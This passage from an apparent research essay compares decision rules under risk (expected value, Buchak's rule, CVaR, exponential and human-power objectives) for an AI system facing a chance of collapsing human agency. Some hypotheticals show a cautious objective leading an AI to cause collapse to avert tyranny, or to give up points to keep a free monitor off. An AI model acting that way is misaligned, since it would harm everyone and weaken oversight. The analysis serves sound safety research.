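u(100) > 0.10 × u(150) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0),

which simplifies to

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(150) + 0.01 × u(0).

Preferring the 10% chance of 150 in the second choice implies the opposite inequality. The contradiction holds for any value of u(0), so assigning collapse a lower utility does not remove it.

Defenders of independence point to the last column of the table. In those 89 cases, both options in each choice give the same result, so the decision makes no difference. In the other 11 cases, the two choices offer the same options. On this view, someone who chooses differently in the two is responding to something the decision cannot affect.

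Critics reply that the 89 cases determine what kind of gamble it is. In the first choice, they make it possible to guarantee that humans keep their agency, and that guarantee is a property of the whole option, not of any single case.

One compromise is to redescribe the outcomes to include regret, an idea that *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) traces to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Collapse may be worse after turning down a sure 100 than when it was likely anyway. This keeps expected utility intact, but on the values used here, regret would have to make collapse after the refusal more than 400 points worse, which is four times the distance between today and collapse.

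### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects independence. In 2013, building on work by the economist John Quiggin, she defended a rule called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

score = worst + r(chance of at least the second-worst) × (second-worst − worst) + r(chance of at least the third-worst) × (third-worst − second-worst) + …

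The risk function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less and the rule becomes cautious. Buchak regards r as part of a person's strategy for getting what they want. Two people can agree on how good each outcome is and still disagree about whether to secure a decent minimum or try for the best.

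Squaring the probabilities produces Allais's pattern:

- 100 for sure scores 100.
- The gamble scores 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 50 = 98.5.
- The 11% chance of 100 scores 0.11² × 100 = 1.21.
- The 10% chance of 150 scores 0.10² × 150 = 1.5.

Yet the same rule ranks Bold first in the running example. Bold scores 0.98² × 150 = 144.1, Cautious 109.8 and Hold 100. If p is raised to a power k instead of squared, Cautious comes first only when k is above about 16, and Hold only when k is above about 95. Someone with k = 16 would value a 50% chance of 100 at less than 0.002. Allais's pattern appears only when k is between about 1.5 and 4.3, so the caution that explains it is much too mild to put Cautious or Hold ahead of Bold.

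When collapse is rare, raising p to a moderate power k has roughly the same effect as multiplying the chance of collapse by k. Squaring p therefore roughly halves the break-even values of L. Cautious overtakes Bold when L reaches about 912 instead of 1,953, and Hold overtakes Cautious at about 4,890 instead of 9,890.

Other risk functions can give much more weight to rare disasters. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. A power function reaches that ratio at k = 2.6 and still ranks Bold first. A mixture with one third of the weight on the mean and two thirds on CVaR, which is also a form of risk-weighted expected utility, reaches the same ratio. But it ranks Bold first with the tail level at 10%, Cautious at 1%, and Hold at 0.1%. Because the limit only compares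 halves, it doesn't determine how much weight to give the worst 0.1% of outcomes.

The philosophers Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson defend a rival, weighted-linear utility, which bases the extra weight on how bad an outcome is instead of on its rank. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate it with a formula that gives an outcome worth x a relative weight of 1/(1 + x^¼). Collapse at 0 then counts about 4.5 times as heavily as a success worth 150. Bold still scores the highest of the three, at 137.

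A designer can also get caution without giving up the independence axiom. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have an exponential utility function over their own resources, so that they would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It recommends this over Buchak's kind of weighting. However, the proposal is a safeguard against AI systems with bad goals, and being risk-averse about its own resources would not necessarily make an AI cautious about human agency.

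### Why caution can favour extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's rule to the future of humanity and gets a disturbing result. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time. The last column gives each future's weight when k = 1.5.

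| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that peacefully and painlessly raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. The Happy Future Fund clearly has the highest expected value, because it adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years of life.

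At k = 1.5, the ranking reverses. This is only moderate caution, since someone with this attitude would value an even chance of 100 at about 35. The weighting cuts the happy future's contribution to about 3 × 10^11 and makes the miserable future's more negative, at −1.5 × 10^12, which is nearly five times the size of the happy future's. Anything that makes a long future less likely then improves the score, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks first.

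Pettigrew does not ask anyone to act on this conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it, and he is undecided himself. His ranking holds under large changes in the probability of extinction but is sensitive to other numbers. At k = 1.5, making the happy future three times as valuable would reverse it. So would lowering the chance of the miserable future to one in a billion, because the middling future would then matter more.

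Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery, even for someone very cautious. People could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of a miserable future with a chance of a happy or middling one than with a chance of extinction. They also doubt that a peaceful end is possible. The realistic means of extinction, such as a great war or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in the misery that extinction was meant to prevent.

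This is a strong answer to the practical proposal, but it leaves the underlying ranking in place, because an agent with only Pettigrew's three options would still choose the Quiet End Foundation.

They also show that under Buchak's rule, a useful new ability can count as a disadvantage. Suppose civilisations on our planet and a neighbouring one have a 30% chance of all ending in dystopia, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance of all ending in utopia, worth 100 per planet. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², letting a single planet take this gamble scores −2, so the rule ranks extinction higher.

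If humanity ends itself now, the neighbouring planet still takes the gamble, and the score is −2. If humanity waits, it has a 50% chance of gaining the technology to prevent the gamble there too, but the score is −15.5. The new middle outcome reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia, so the rule ranks waiting lower, even though waiting could stop a gamble that the same rule scores as not worth taking. An AI objective meant to protect people's ability to intervene should not have this feature.

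### Which outcome is ranked worst

In Pettigrew's miserable future, a small oligarchy may enslave everyone else. Extinction counts as collapse in the sense used here, but this future does not, because the oligarchs can still steer events. An AI system that ranked this future below extinction, as Pettigrew does, and concentrated on the worst case could therefore cause collapse to prevent tyranny.

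The same thing can happen on the running example's scale. Suppose today scores 100, collapse 0 and a lasting tyranny −10,000. The system can leave things as they are, with some chance of tyranny, or cause collapse for certain. The table gives the chance of tyranny above which the system would choose collapse under each rule.

| Rule | Chance of tyranny above which it chooses collapse |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.99% |
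| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(p) = p² | 0.50% |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.05% |
| Maximin | 0 |

The more weight a rule puts on the worst case, the sooner it gives up human agency. If collapse scored below −10,000, none of the four rules would ever select it here. So a rule focused on the worst case protects agency only if the designer ranks collapse below every other outcome, including futures full of suffering in which some people keep control.

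Many people would reject that ranking, since they would rather humanity died out than lived in permanent torment. If a designer gives different kinds of collapse different scores, a worst-case rule could also lead an AI to cause one kind to avoid another.

### Choosing for other people

A person may be free to choose their own attitude to risk without being entitled to impose it on others. Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to climb a stretch where a fall would badly injure everyone. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because the attitudes of cautious people should count for more when others could be harmed.

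Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In one of her examples, a driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to make them late by getting the belts repaired first. Because nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious.

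Pettigrew considers this too strict, because even a one-in-a-million chance that someone would object could rule out a risk. Governments may build nuclear power stations, for instance, even though some reasonable people think the danger outweighs the benefit. He suggests averaging everyone's risk functions, giving extra weight to cautious people's, whenever a decision could cause harm.

This average makes less difference than one might expect when the risk of collapse is small. Suppose half the population has k = 1, while the cautious half has k = 3 and gets two thirds of the weight. A small chance of collapse then counts about 2.3 times as much as under expected value. Bold still ranks first if collapse scores 0.

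Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes should count at all, except when someone acts as their elected representative or legal proxy. They think the hikers' case is really about consent, since the leader would expose people to serious harm without their agreement. They also use Allais's pattern to show that following everyone's attitude can conflict with treating people impartially. If the numbers from the first table are benefits to two people, Ann and Bob, the choice could look like this.

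| Cases out of 100 | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann 100, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 100 |
| 10 | Ann 100, Bob 150 | Ann 150, Bob 100 |
| 89 | Ann 100, Bob 0 | Ann 100, Bob 0 |

If both have Allais's preferences, both prefer the first policy. Ann gets her sure 100, and Bob gets the 10% chance of 150 that he prefers to an 11% chance of 100. But in every case the two policies produce the same benefits, though sometimes with Ann's and Bob's swapped. A policymaker who cares only about outcomes, not about who gets what, has no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

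Mogensen uses a similar example to argue instead that we should respect people's attitudes so that we can justify a risk to each person who bears it, which favours the first policy. Pettigrew's averaging method adds up everyone's welfare within each outcome before applying a risk function, so it can go against what everybody wants. Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes cannot justify this method. The conflict is less serious for collapse, because Ann and Bob would lose their agency together.

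His main objection concerns decisions that affect who will exist. Someone who might never be born has no level of welfare in the futures without them, so their risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined. One fix is to calculate this value for each person within every possible population, then apply the risk function again across populations.

Mogensen gives an example from Timothy L. Williamson in which this goes wrong. There are three equally likely cases, and everyone has r(p) = p². In the first, Afryea has a welfare of 4 and Csaba has 0. In the second, Afryea has 10, and Csaba and a third person, Beom-seok, have 0. In the third, Beom-seok has 10, Afryea has 0 and Csaba does not exist. The total score is about 6.7.

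Now suppose that Csaba would also exist in the third case, with a welfare of 1, a life worth living. Nobody is worse off, but the score falls to about 4.6. The second and third cases now contain the same people, so the method discounts for risk twice, first for each person across those two cases and then across populations.

Mogensen knows of no method that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies. One option is to count only the attitudes of people who will exist whatever happens. An AI system could then apply Buchak's default on behalf of people alive today, but it would need a different reason to be cautious on behalf of future generations.

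Choices can also change the relevant attitudes to risk. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, someone can have a child now who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or they can wait and have a different child, who is certain to be fairly satisfied and will grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have made the other choice.

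### Matching an AI to the people it serves

AI systems that book travel or invest money already have to take risks for someone else. In a report written with funding from OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two models for setting an AI agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, as a personal representative might. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or limits the attitude and users choose from a menu, much as investors choose between conservative and aggressive pension funds.

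They favour the off-the-shelf tool, partly because attitudes are hard to measure. People's choices between imaginary lotteries predict their real choices poorly, and different tests often give different results for the same person. Asking people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 is cruder but more reliable. A developer could use these ratings to sort users into five groups, each with its own agent. Depending on the group, the agent would get the user to the airport between one and six hours before an international flight. The developer could also refuse to offer reckless settings.

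Developers probably shouldn't always default to caution, although Buchak's principle would suggest it. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client also does harm, by depriving the client of likely gains. Treating a missed gain as less serious than an equal loss already assumes an aversion to risk.

Neither model applies well to collapse. A user who answers 9 out of 10 has accepted risks to their own savings and flights, but an AI system that chose Bold for that user would impose a 2% chance of collapse on everyone else. A menu does not help either, because the boldest user's choice would set the risk for all the others. The report recognises that developers have duties to society as well as to users, and for collapse the duties to society would have to come first.

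Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the question of whom an AI acts for the "moral proxy problem". If a self-driving car stands in for its owner, it may be as risk averse as a reasonable driver. If it stands in for the designers or regulators who control thousands of cars, Thoma argues that each car should be risk neutral, because this almost certainly leads to better results overall. When everyone shares the risk, an AI more naturally stands in for a designer or regulator. But Thoma's argument for risk neutrality does not apply to a collapse of human agency, because no gains elsewhere could offset it.

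## Do the rules stay consistent over time and many choices?

Most of the comparisons so far involve a single choice, but an AI system makes many choices and learns between them. A rule is time consistent if the plan it ranks best at the start still ranks best at later steps. Expected value and expected utility are time consistent, but CVaR and Buchak's rule are not, so a system using either of those two may switch plans partway and take more or less risk of collapse than it first planned.

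### A plan that CVaR later rejects

Suppose there is a 95% chance that things go well, with an outcome worth 200, and a 5% chance of a crisis in which the system must choose between Hold and Bold. The system's objective is CVaR at 5%.

If the system plans in advance, the worst 5% of cases are exactly those with a crisis. Hold gives 100 in all of them, so it scores 100. Bold averages 147 across them and scores 147, so the system plans to choose Bold.

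When the crisis comes, the tail now contains only the worst 5% of what can still happen, and in those cases Bold averages 90. Hold scores 100, so the system drops its plan.

The ranking reverses even though Bold hasn't changed. Before anyone knows whether the crisis will happen, the whole crisis lies inside the tail, and CVaR averages everything in the tail, just as expected value would. Once the crisis is certain, the tail covers only the worst 5% of crisis outcomes, and two in five of those end in collapse. The same reversal happens whenever the initial probability of the crisis is below about 83%. Expected value can't reverse like this, because the good outcome adds the same 190 points to both plans.

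Buchak's rule can reverse in a more dangerous direction. Suppose a system has an 89% chance of getting 100 outright. Otherwise, it must choose between a sure 100 and a gamble with a 10-in-11 chance of 150 and a 1-in-11 chance of collapse. With r(p) = p², planning to take the sure 100 scores 100 and planning to gamble scores 98.5, so the system plans to take the sure 100, as in Allais's first choice. But if the choice arises, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 150, or about 124, so the system abandons its safe plan and takes about a 9% chance of collapse.

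### Planning step by step

The easiest way to find a long plan is to work backwards from the last step, but this is difficult when a rule's later rankings can contradict its earlier ones. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a way to work backwards with CVaR, and many researchers adopted it, including for the motion of automated vehicles.

Their method changes the tail level as events unfold. In the crisis example, the level would rise from 5% to 100% when the crisis came, because the crisis makes up all of the worst 5% of outcomes. At 100%, Bold still ranks higher. The method finds the right levels using the fact that CVaR is the worst average an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities within a limit. The adversary divides the allowed change among the situations that might arise, and each situation's share sets its tail level.

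*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can choose the wrong plan, however finely it divides the tail levels. In the paper's counterexample, the tail level is 50% and two situations are equally likely. In the first, the system can take 0 for sure or a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. In the second, it gets 10. The worst half of cases averages −14 if the system plans to gamble and 0 if it plans to take the sure 0. The best possible score is therefore 0, but the method reports 4.

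The error comes from the order of moves. In the true problem, the system fixes its plan and the adversary then picks the worst probabilities for that plan. In Chow's method, the adversary moves first and the system then picks the best action for each resulting tail level, an advantage it doesn't have in the true problem. At the division the method selects, the gamble ties with the sure 0, so the method could return the gamble, whose true score is −14.

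Godbout and Durand (2025) showed in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the method can score a plan too high but never too low. They also gave an example where no single policy of this kind is best for every starting tail level, so a designer can't always solve the problem once and use that solution for every degree of caution.

The proof by Hau and colleagues does not affect an older approach that tracks reward instead. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR measures shortfalls from a threshold. Once the threshold is fixed, minimising the average shortfall is an ordinary expected value problem, as long as the system tracks how much reward it still needs to reach the threshold. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this approach to plan backwards from the last step. The drawback is that the approach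 takes a lot of computation, since the running total can take any value.

Another response is to change the objective. *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs and Uncertainty Quantifications for Robust MDPs* defines a new, time-consistent measure that step-by-step planning can compute efficiently. But a designer who wanted the average of the worst 5% of cases would get a different number.

### Commit, re-solve or nest

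In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) compare three main ways to use CVaR over several steps. The system can commit to its original plan, apply CVaR afresh at each step, or nest CVaR. Nesting means scoring the last choice with CVaR, treating that score as a sure outcome, and applying CVaR again one step earlier.

| Approach | Choice in the crisis | Score in advance |
|---|---|---|
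| Commit | Bold | 147 |
| Re-solve | Hold, after planning Bold | 100 |
| Nest | Hold, as planned | 100 |

Committing to a plan gives the best score as measured at the start, but the system must later take an option that its rule, when reapplied, ranks second. People who chose CVaR to make the system cautious would see it take a 2% risk of collapse in the middle of a crisis. In principle, the system could justify this by letting its tail level vary over time, but *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the right sequence of levels is hard to derive.

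Re-solving needs no commitment, but the system can't rely on its own plans. It may waste effort preparing for Bold and then choose Hold.

Nesting makes the plans consistent, but it can exaggerate unlikely dangers. Two 5% setbacks in a row have a probability of 1 in 400, yet nested CVaR at 5% gives the same score as if both were certain. The same happens with four in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 160,000. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, a nested planner accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. The score also depends on how often the system reviews its plan, which is why *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), a paper on managing financial risk, applies its measure once, to the final result.

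### Money pumps and unwanted information

A system that re-solves can fall into a money pump, as can one that ignores tiny probabilities. Suppose the system in the crisis example starts with a plan to choose Hold, and someone offers to change the plan to Bold for 1 point. The system accepts, because 146 is more than 100. If the crisis comes, the same person offers to change the plan back for another point. The system accepts again, because 98 is more than 89. It is back to its original plan and has lost 2 points. If the crisis never comes, it has still lost 1 point.

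A system that predicts the second trade will refuse the first, but it would then give up as many as 47 points to bind itself to Bold.

Refusing free information is more worrying than losing points in an AI that might cause collapse. Suppose the tail level is 10%, at which Bold scores 120 and beats Hold. A free monitor would give a warning in 10% of cases. Every collapse would come after a warning, so the chance of collapse after a warning would be 20%. After a warning, the system could retreat to today's position, worth 100.

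After a warning, continuing with Bold scores 0, because the worst 10% of cases are then all collapses. The system would therefore retreat, so Bold could no longer end in collapse. Judged in advance, however, the worst 10% of cases are now all retreats, and Bold scores 100 with the monitor but 120 without it. A system that foresees its own retreat would give up as many as 20 points to keep the monitor off, while one that commits to its plan would accept the monitor and ignore the warnings.

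A system that maximizes expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information, because it can always ignore what it learns, and if it changes course, it makes the change it would have chosen in advance. Lowering the score for collapse would also solve the problem in this example, since having the monitor ranks higher under CVaR once collapse scores below −100.

### The exponential rule

The exponential rule is a form of expected utility that becomes more cautious as a single number, its strength k, increases. In base 2, the score is

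score = −(1/k) × log₂(probability 1 × 2^(−k × value 1) + probability 2 × 2^(−k × value 2) + …).

The rule gives each outcome a weight that doubles with every 1/k-point drop in the outcome's score. It then averages these weights and converts the result back into points.

With k = 0.05, the weight doubles with every 20-point drop. Collapse has a weight of 1, and Bold's success has a weight of 2^(−7.5), or about 0.0055. The average is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0055 = 0.0254. Its base-2 logarithm is −5.30, and dividing by −0.05 gives a score of 106.0.

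| Strength k | Hold | Cautious | Bold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 109.8 | 144.8 | Bold |
| 0.05 | 100 | 108.8 | 106.0 | Cautious |
| 0.1 | 100 | 93.9 | 56.4 | Hold |

The choice changes from Bold to Cautious at a strength of about 0.048 and from Cautious to Hold at about 0.088. Like λ, the strength depends on the units, and the designer has to choose it.

The rule also limits how much risk a large gain can justify. An option loses to Hold if its chance of collapse is above 2^(−100k), however good the outcome would be if it succeeded. This limit is about 3.1% at k = 0.05. At k = 0.1 it is just below 0.1%, so no gain could make Cautious acceptable.

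In the crisis example, the rule prefers Bold both in advance and once the crisis arrives. With k = 0.05, Bold scores 176.6 and Hold 173.0 in advance, and Bold scores 106.0 and Hold 100 in the crisis. The average weight for the whole plan is 95% of the weight for 200 plus 5% of the average weight within the crisis, so whichever option is better in the crisis is also better in advance. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that one policy can therefore be best for every part of the problem, which is not generally true of other risk measures.

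### What time consistency rules out

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that the exponential rules are the only ones that meet all of these conditions:

- The score depends only on how likely each outcome is.
- Improving an outcome never lowers the score.
- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the score by that amount, and a sure 0 scores 0.
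- Any chance of a loss, with nothing to gain, scores below 0.
- Replacing the rest of a plan with its later score leaves today's score unchanged.

The theorem assumes that outcomes are bounded and that new, independent random events occur at each step. The family includes risk-seeking rules, which have a negative k. Expected value is the limit as k approaches 0, and the worst case is the limit as k grows without bound. Within the family, only these two limits are coherent in the sense described earlier. CVaR is coherent too, but at any tail level strictly between 0 and 100% it lies outside the family, so it can't meet all the conditions.

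Nested CVaR does not meet the first condition, because two plans with the same chances of every outcome can get different scores if information about the outcome arrives at different times. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that almost all nested measures have this odd property.

The condition about fixed amounts is easier to question, because it makes the system equally cautious however well off the world already is, whereas in Jones's model richer people should accept less risk. Kupper and Schachermayer proved a version without this condition, though with somewhat stronger technical requirements. Time consistency then allows any expected utility rule with a continuous, increasing utility function. A designer can therefore be consistent and cautious without the exponential rule, by maximising expected value with a very low score for collapse.

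Even maximin, the worst-case limit, is consistent only in a weak sense. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that a plan that is optimal at first can stop being optimal later if some improvements don't raise the score. Suppose one possible future ends in collapse whatever the system does. Maximin then gives every plan a score of 0, so a plan to choose Bold in a different future ties for best. But if that different future arrives, Hold ranks first.

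Consistency also depends on how one scores the later steps. Shapiro and Li show that for almost any plan, as long as no other plan is better in every case, one can construct ways of scoring the later steps that make it consistent. Being consistent by some standard is therefore only a weak reason to choose a plan, and it matters more whether the plan is consistent by the standard the designer would endorse when the crisis arrives.

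### Taking the same risk many times

A time-consistent rule can still allow a large total risk. Taking an independent 0.1% risk of collapse 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of collapse.

Suppose the system can use Cautious any number of times. Each use adds 10 points and carries a separate 0.1% chance of collapse, which reduces the total to 0 and ends the series. The table shows when the system would stop under each rule.

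| Rule | Uses before stopping | Total chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, collapse at 0 | 989 | 62.8% |
| Expected value, collapse at −9,000 | 89 | 8.5% |
| CVaR at 5%, committed to its plan | 20 | 2.0% |
| CVaR at 5%, re-solved or nested | 39 | 3.8% |
| Exponential rule, k = 0.05 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |

If collapse scores 0, expected value favours another use until there are 9,990 points to lose. The system never has a reason to change this plan partway through, but following it carries a 63% chance of collapse.

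CVaR is more cautious, but recalculating the plan nearly doubles the risk. The system first plans to stop after 20 uses. After 20 safe uses, it recalculates the tail without the risks it has already survived, so it continues to 39 uses in total.

Nested CVaR also leads to 39 uses, although it is consistent over time. It treats each 0.1% risk as if it were 2% but ignores the total risk. It can therefore be too strict about a chain of unlikely events and too lenient about many small risks.

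These figures assume that each use carries a separate 0.1% risk. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that the design has a fatal flaw that would show up at the first use, the total risk over 1,000 uses is still 0.1%.

### One choice or the whole fleet's?

In the moral proxy problem, Thoma's case for risk neutrality depends on judging a whole fleet's choices together instead of one at a time.

In one of her examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Someone considering a single case could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But over 100 independent cases, taking the gamble every time saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so always refusing it looks too cautious.

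In another example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. A driver might still prefer to stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Thoma accepts that judging the fleet as a whole has a drawback, because designers or regulators would impose choices that individuals used to make for themselves.

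Individuals also make many choices over a lifetime. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argued that Buchak's rule therefore gives nearly the same advice as expected utility when people choose whole courses of action instead of single acts. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, tested this kind of argument on a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101. With r(p) = p², the sure cure ranks higher if the choice comes up once, but the gamble ranks higher if it comes up 11 times or more. The gamble needs 55 repetitions to rank higher with r(p) = p⁴, and well over 1,000 with r(p) = p⁵.

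The exponential rule ranks two options the same way however often the choice is repeated. Its score for a sum of independent risks is the sum of their separate scores, so repeating a choice multiplies both options' scores by the same number.

Wilkinson concludes that risk aversion still makes a difference in the cases where it matters most. For any finite number of later choices, some decision has stakes so high that the cautious rule and expected value still give different answers. A political leader deciding whether to start a war might face such a decision.

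Collapse is an even clearer exception. If 1,000 separate worlds each used Cautious once, their total would almost certainly be within a few hundred points of 109,890, compared with 100,000 if every world held. Cautious would do worse only if at least 91 worlds collapsed, so it is nearly certain to give the higher total.

But if a single world uses Cautious 1,000 times, the first collapse wipes out the earlier gains and prevents any later ones. Thoma's rescue centre, by contrast, can fail to save anyone in one case and still send out a team the next day.

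Judging the whole fleet together is still useful, but it leads to the opposite advice. To keep the total risk over 1,000 independent choices below 1%, a designer has to keep the risk of each choice below about one in 100,000. Cautious carries 100 times that risk, even though a single use might look acceptable.

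## How would an objective built on human power make the trade?

The rules so far require the designer to decide separately how bad losing human agency would be. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes making human power the quantity that the AI system is designed to increase. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives most of the formulas from axioms.

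Power here means the ability to attain a wide range of goals. The system considers many goals that a person might have and tries to keep as many as possible within reach, without trying to find out what anyone wants.

### From goals to a score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Capability. For each person and each possible goal, the system estimates how likely the person would be to attain the goal by trying, with a discount for delay. Capability C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise C = γ_h × (expected C one step later), where γ_h is slightly below 1.
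2. Individual power. I = log₂(sum over goals of C^ζ), where ζ is greater than 1. The unit is the bit.
3. Everyone's power. A = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξI)).
4. Long-term power. Score = −log₂ E[(sum over time of γ_r^t × 2^(−ηA))^ρ], where t counts steps from now and E is the average over possible futures.
5. Choice. The probability of taking an action is proportional to 2^(β × score), using the score that the action leads to.

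Someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so two goals give 1 bit and 1,024 goals give 10. Someone who gets the same result whatever they do has 0 bits.

Raising C to the power ζ favours reliable control. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each with a capability of one half, so it is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

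In the third step, each person adds a penalty of 2^(−ξI). With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with no power, one half for someone with 1 bit, and about a thousandth for someone with 10 bits. The people with the least power therefore have the most influence on the result. The fourth step treats moments in time and possible futures in a similar way.

The last step favours high scores but does not always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham expect any measure of power to miss something important, and worry that a system that fully maximised the measure could badly damage whatever the measure left out.

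### Which parts the axioms settle

The exponential forms come mainly from an axiom called delay invariance. If everyone's capabilities shrink by the same factor, perhaps because everything takes longer, the ranking of situations should not change. Such a change subtracts the same number of bits from everyone. An independence axiom requires the aggregate to depend on a sum with one term per person, and only sums of linear or exponential terms rank situations the same way after this shift.

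Two more axioms narrow the choice. Adding an all-powerful person must leave the aggregate unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise it. Only the function −2^(−ξI), with ξ above 0, satisfies both. The logarithms come from requiring that a person's power over two unconnected parts of life equal the sum of their power over each.

The axioms settle less about time and uncertainty. For each, they allow formulas that are neutral towards unevenness, favour it or avoid it. Heitzig and Potham choose formulas that avoid it in both cases, because they want the system to even out power over time and to reduce uncertainty.

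With the neutral formula for uncertainty, the system would maximise the expected number of bits in a single period. Bits have no upper limit, so a large enough gain would justify any chance of collapse short of certainty. The axioms alone therefore don't make the objective cautious about collapse.

After this choice, the designer still has to set several numbers. The table gives the values Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 experiment.

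| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Value in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| ζ | Favours goals that people can attain reliably | 2 |
| ξ | Protects the least powerful people more | 1 |
| η | Evens out power over time | 1.1 |
| ρ | Avoids uncertainty more | 1 |
| γ_h, γ_r | Gives more weight to later goals and later power | 0.99 |
| β | Makes the best-scoring action more likely | 5 |

There is a symmetry argument for ζ = 2, but the axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. Only ρ = 1 lets the system calculate the score one step at a time, which is a practical advantage.

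### How much risk of collapse it accepts

The largest acceptable risk of collapse follows from the papers' formulas, though the papers don't calculate it. In a single period where everyone has I bits and collapse would leave everyone with 0, an option scores higher when its average value of 2^(−ξηρI) is lower. The number of people multiplies every outcome equally, so it cancels out.

This quantity is 1 after collapse and approaches 0 as power grows without limit. An option with a probability p of collapse therefore has an average of at least p, however large the gain if it succeeds. It can beat leaving things as they are only if

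p < 2^(−ξηρI).

With all three parameters at 1 and everyone at 10 bits, the limit is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. The settings in the 2025 experiment would make it about 0.05%.

With ρ = 1, the objective is ordinary expected utility on a bounded scale. With the other two parameters also at 1, each person's utility is 1 − 2^(−I), which is 0 after collapse, 0.999 at 10 bits and never more than 1. This utility has the same shape as Jones's consumption curve with γ = 2 when plotted against 2^I, the effective number of goals within reach. The objective is cautious because of this scale, not because of a new decision rule, so it also has the weaknesses of bounded utility.

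To apply it to the running example, suppose 10 points correspond to 1 bit per person. Hold then keeps everyone at 10 bits, Cautious offers 11 and Bold offers 15. For each option, the table gives the guaranteed number of bits that would be equally good.

| Option | ξηρ = 1 | ξηρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 10 |
| Cautious | 9.39 | 10.88 |
| Bold | 5.64 | 10.60 |

Hold ranks first in the first column and Cautious in the second. The scores in these columns are the exponential rule's scores at strengths 0.1 and 0.05, divided by 10, because the two calculations are the same in a single period.

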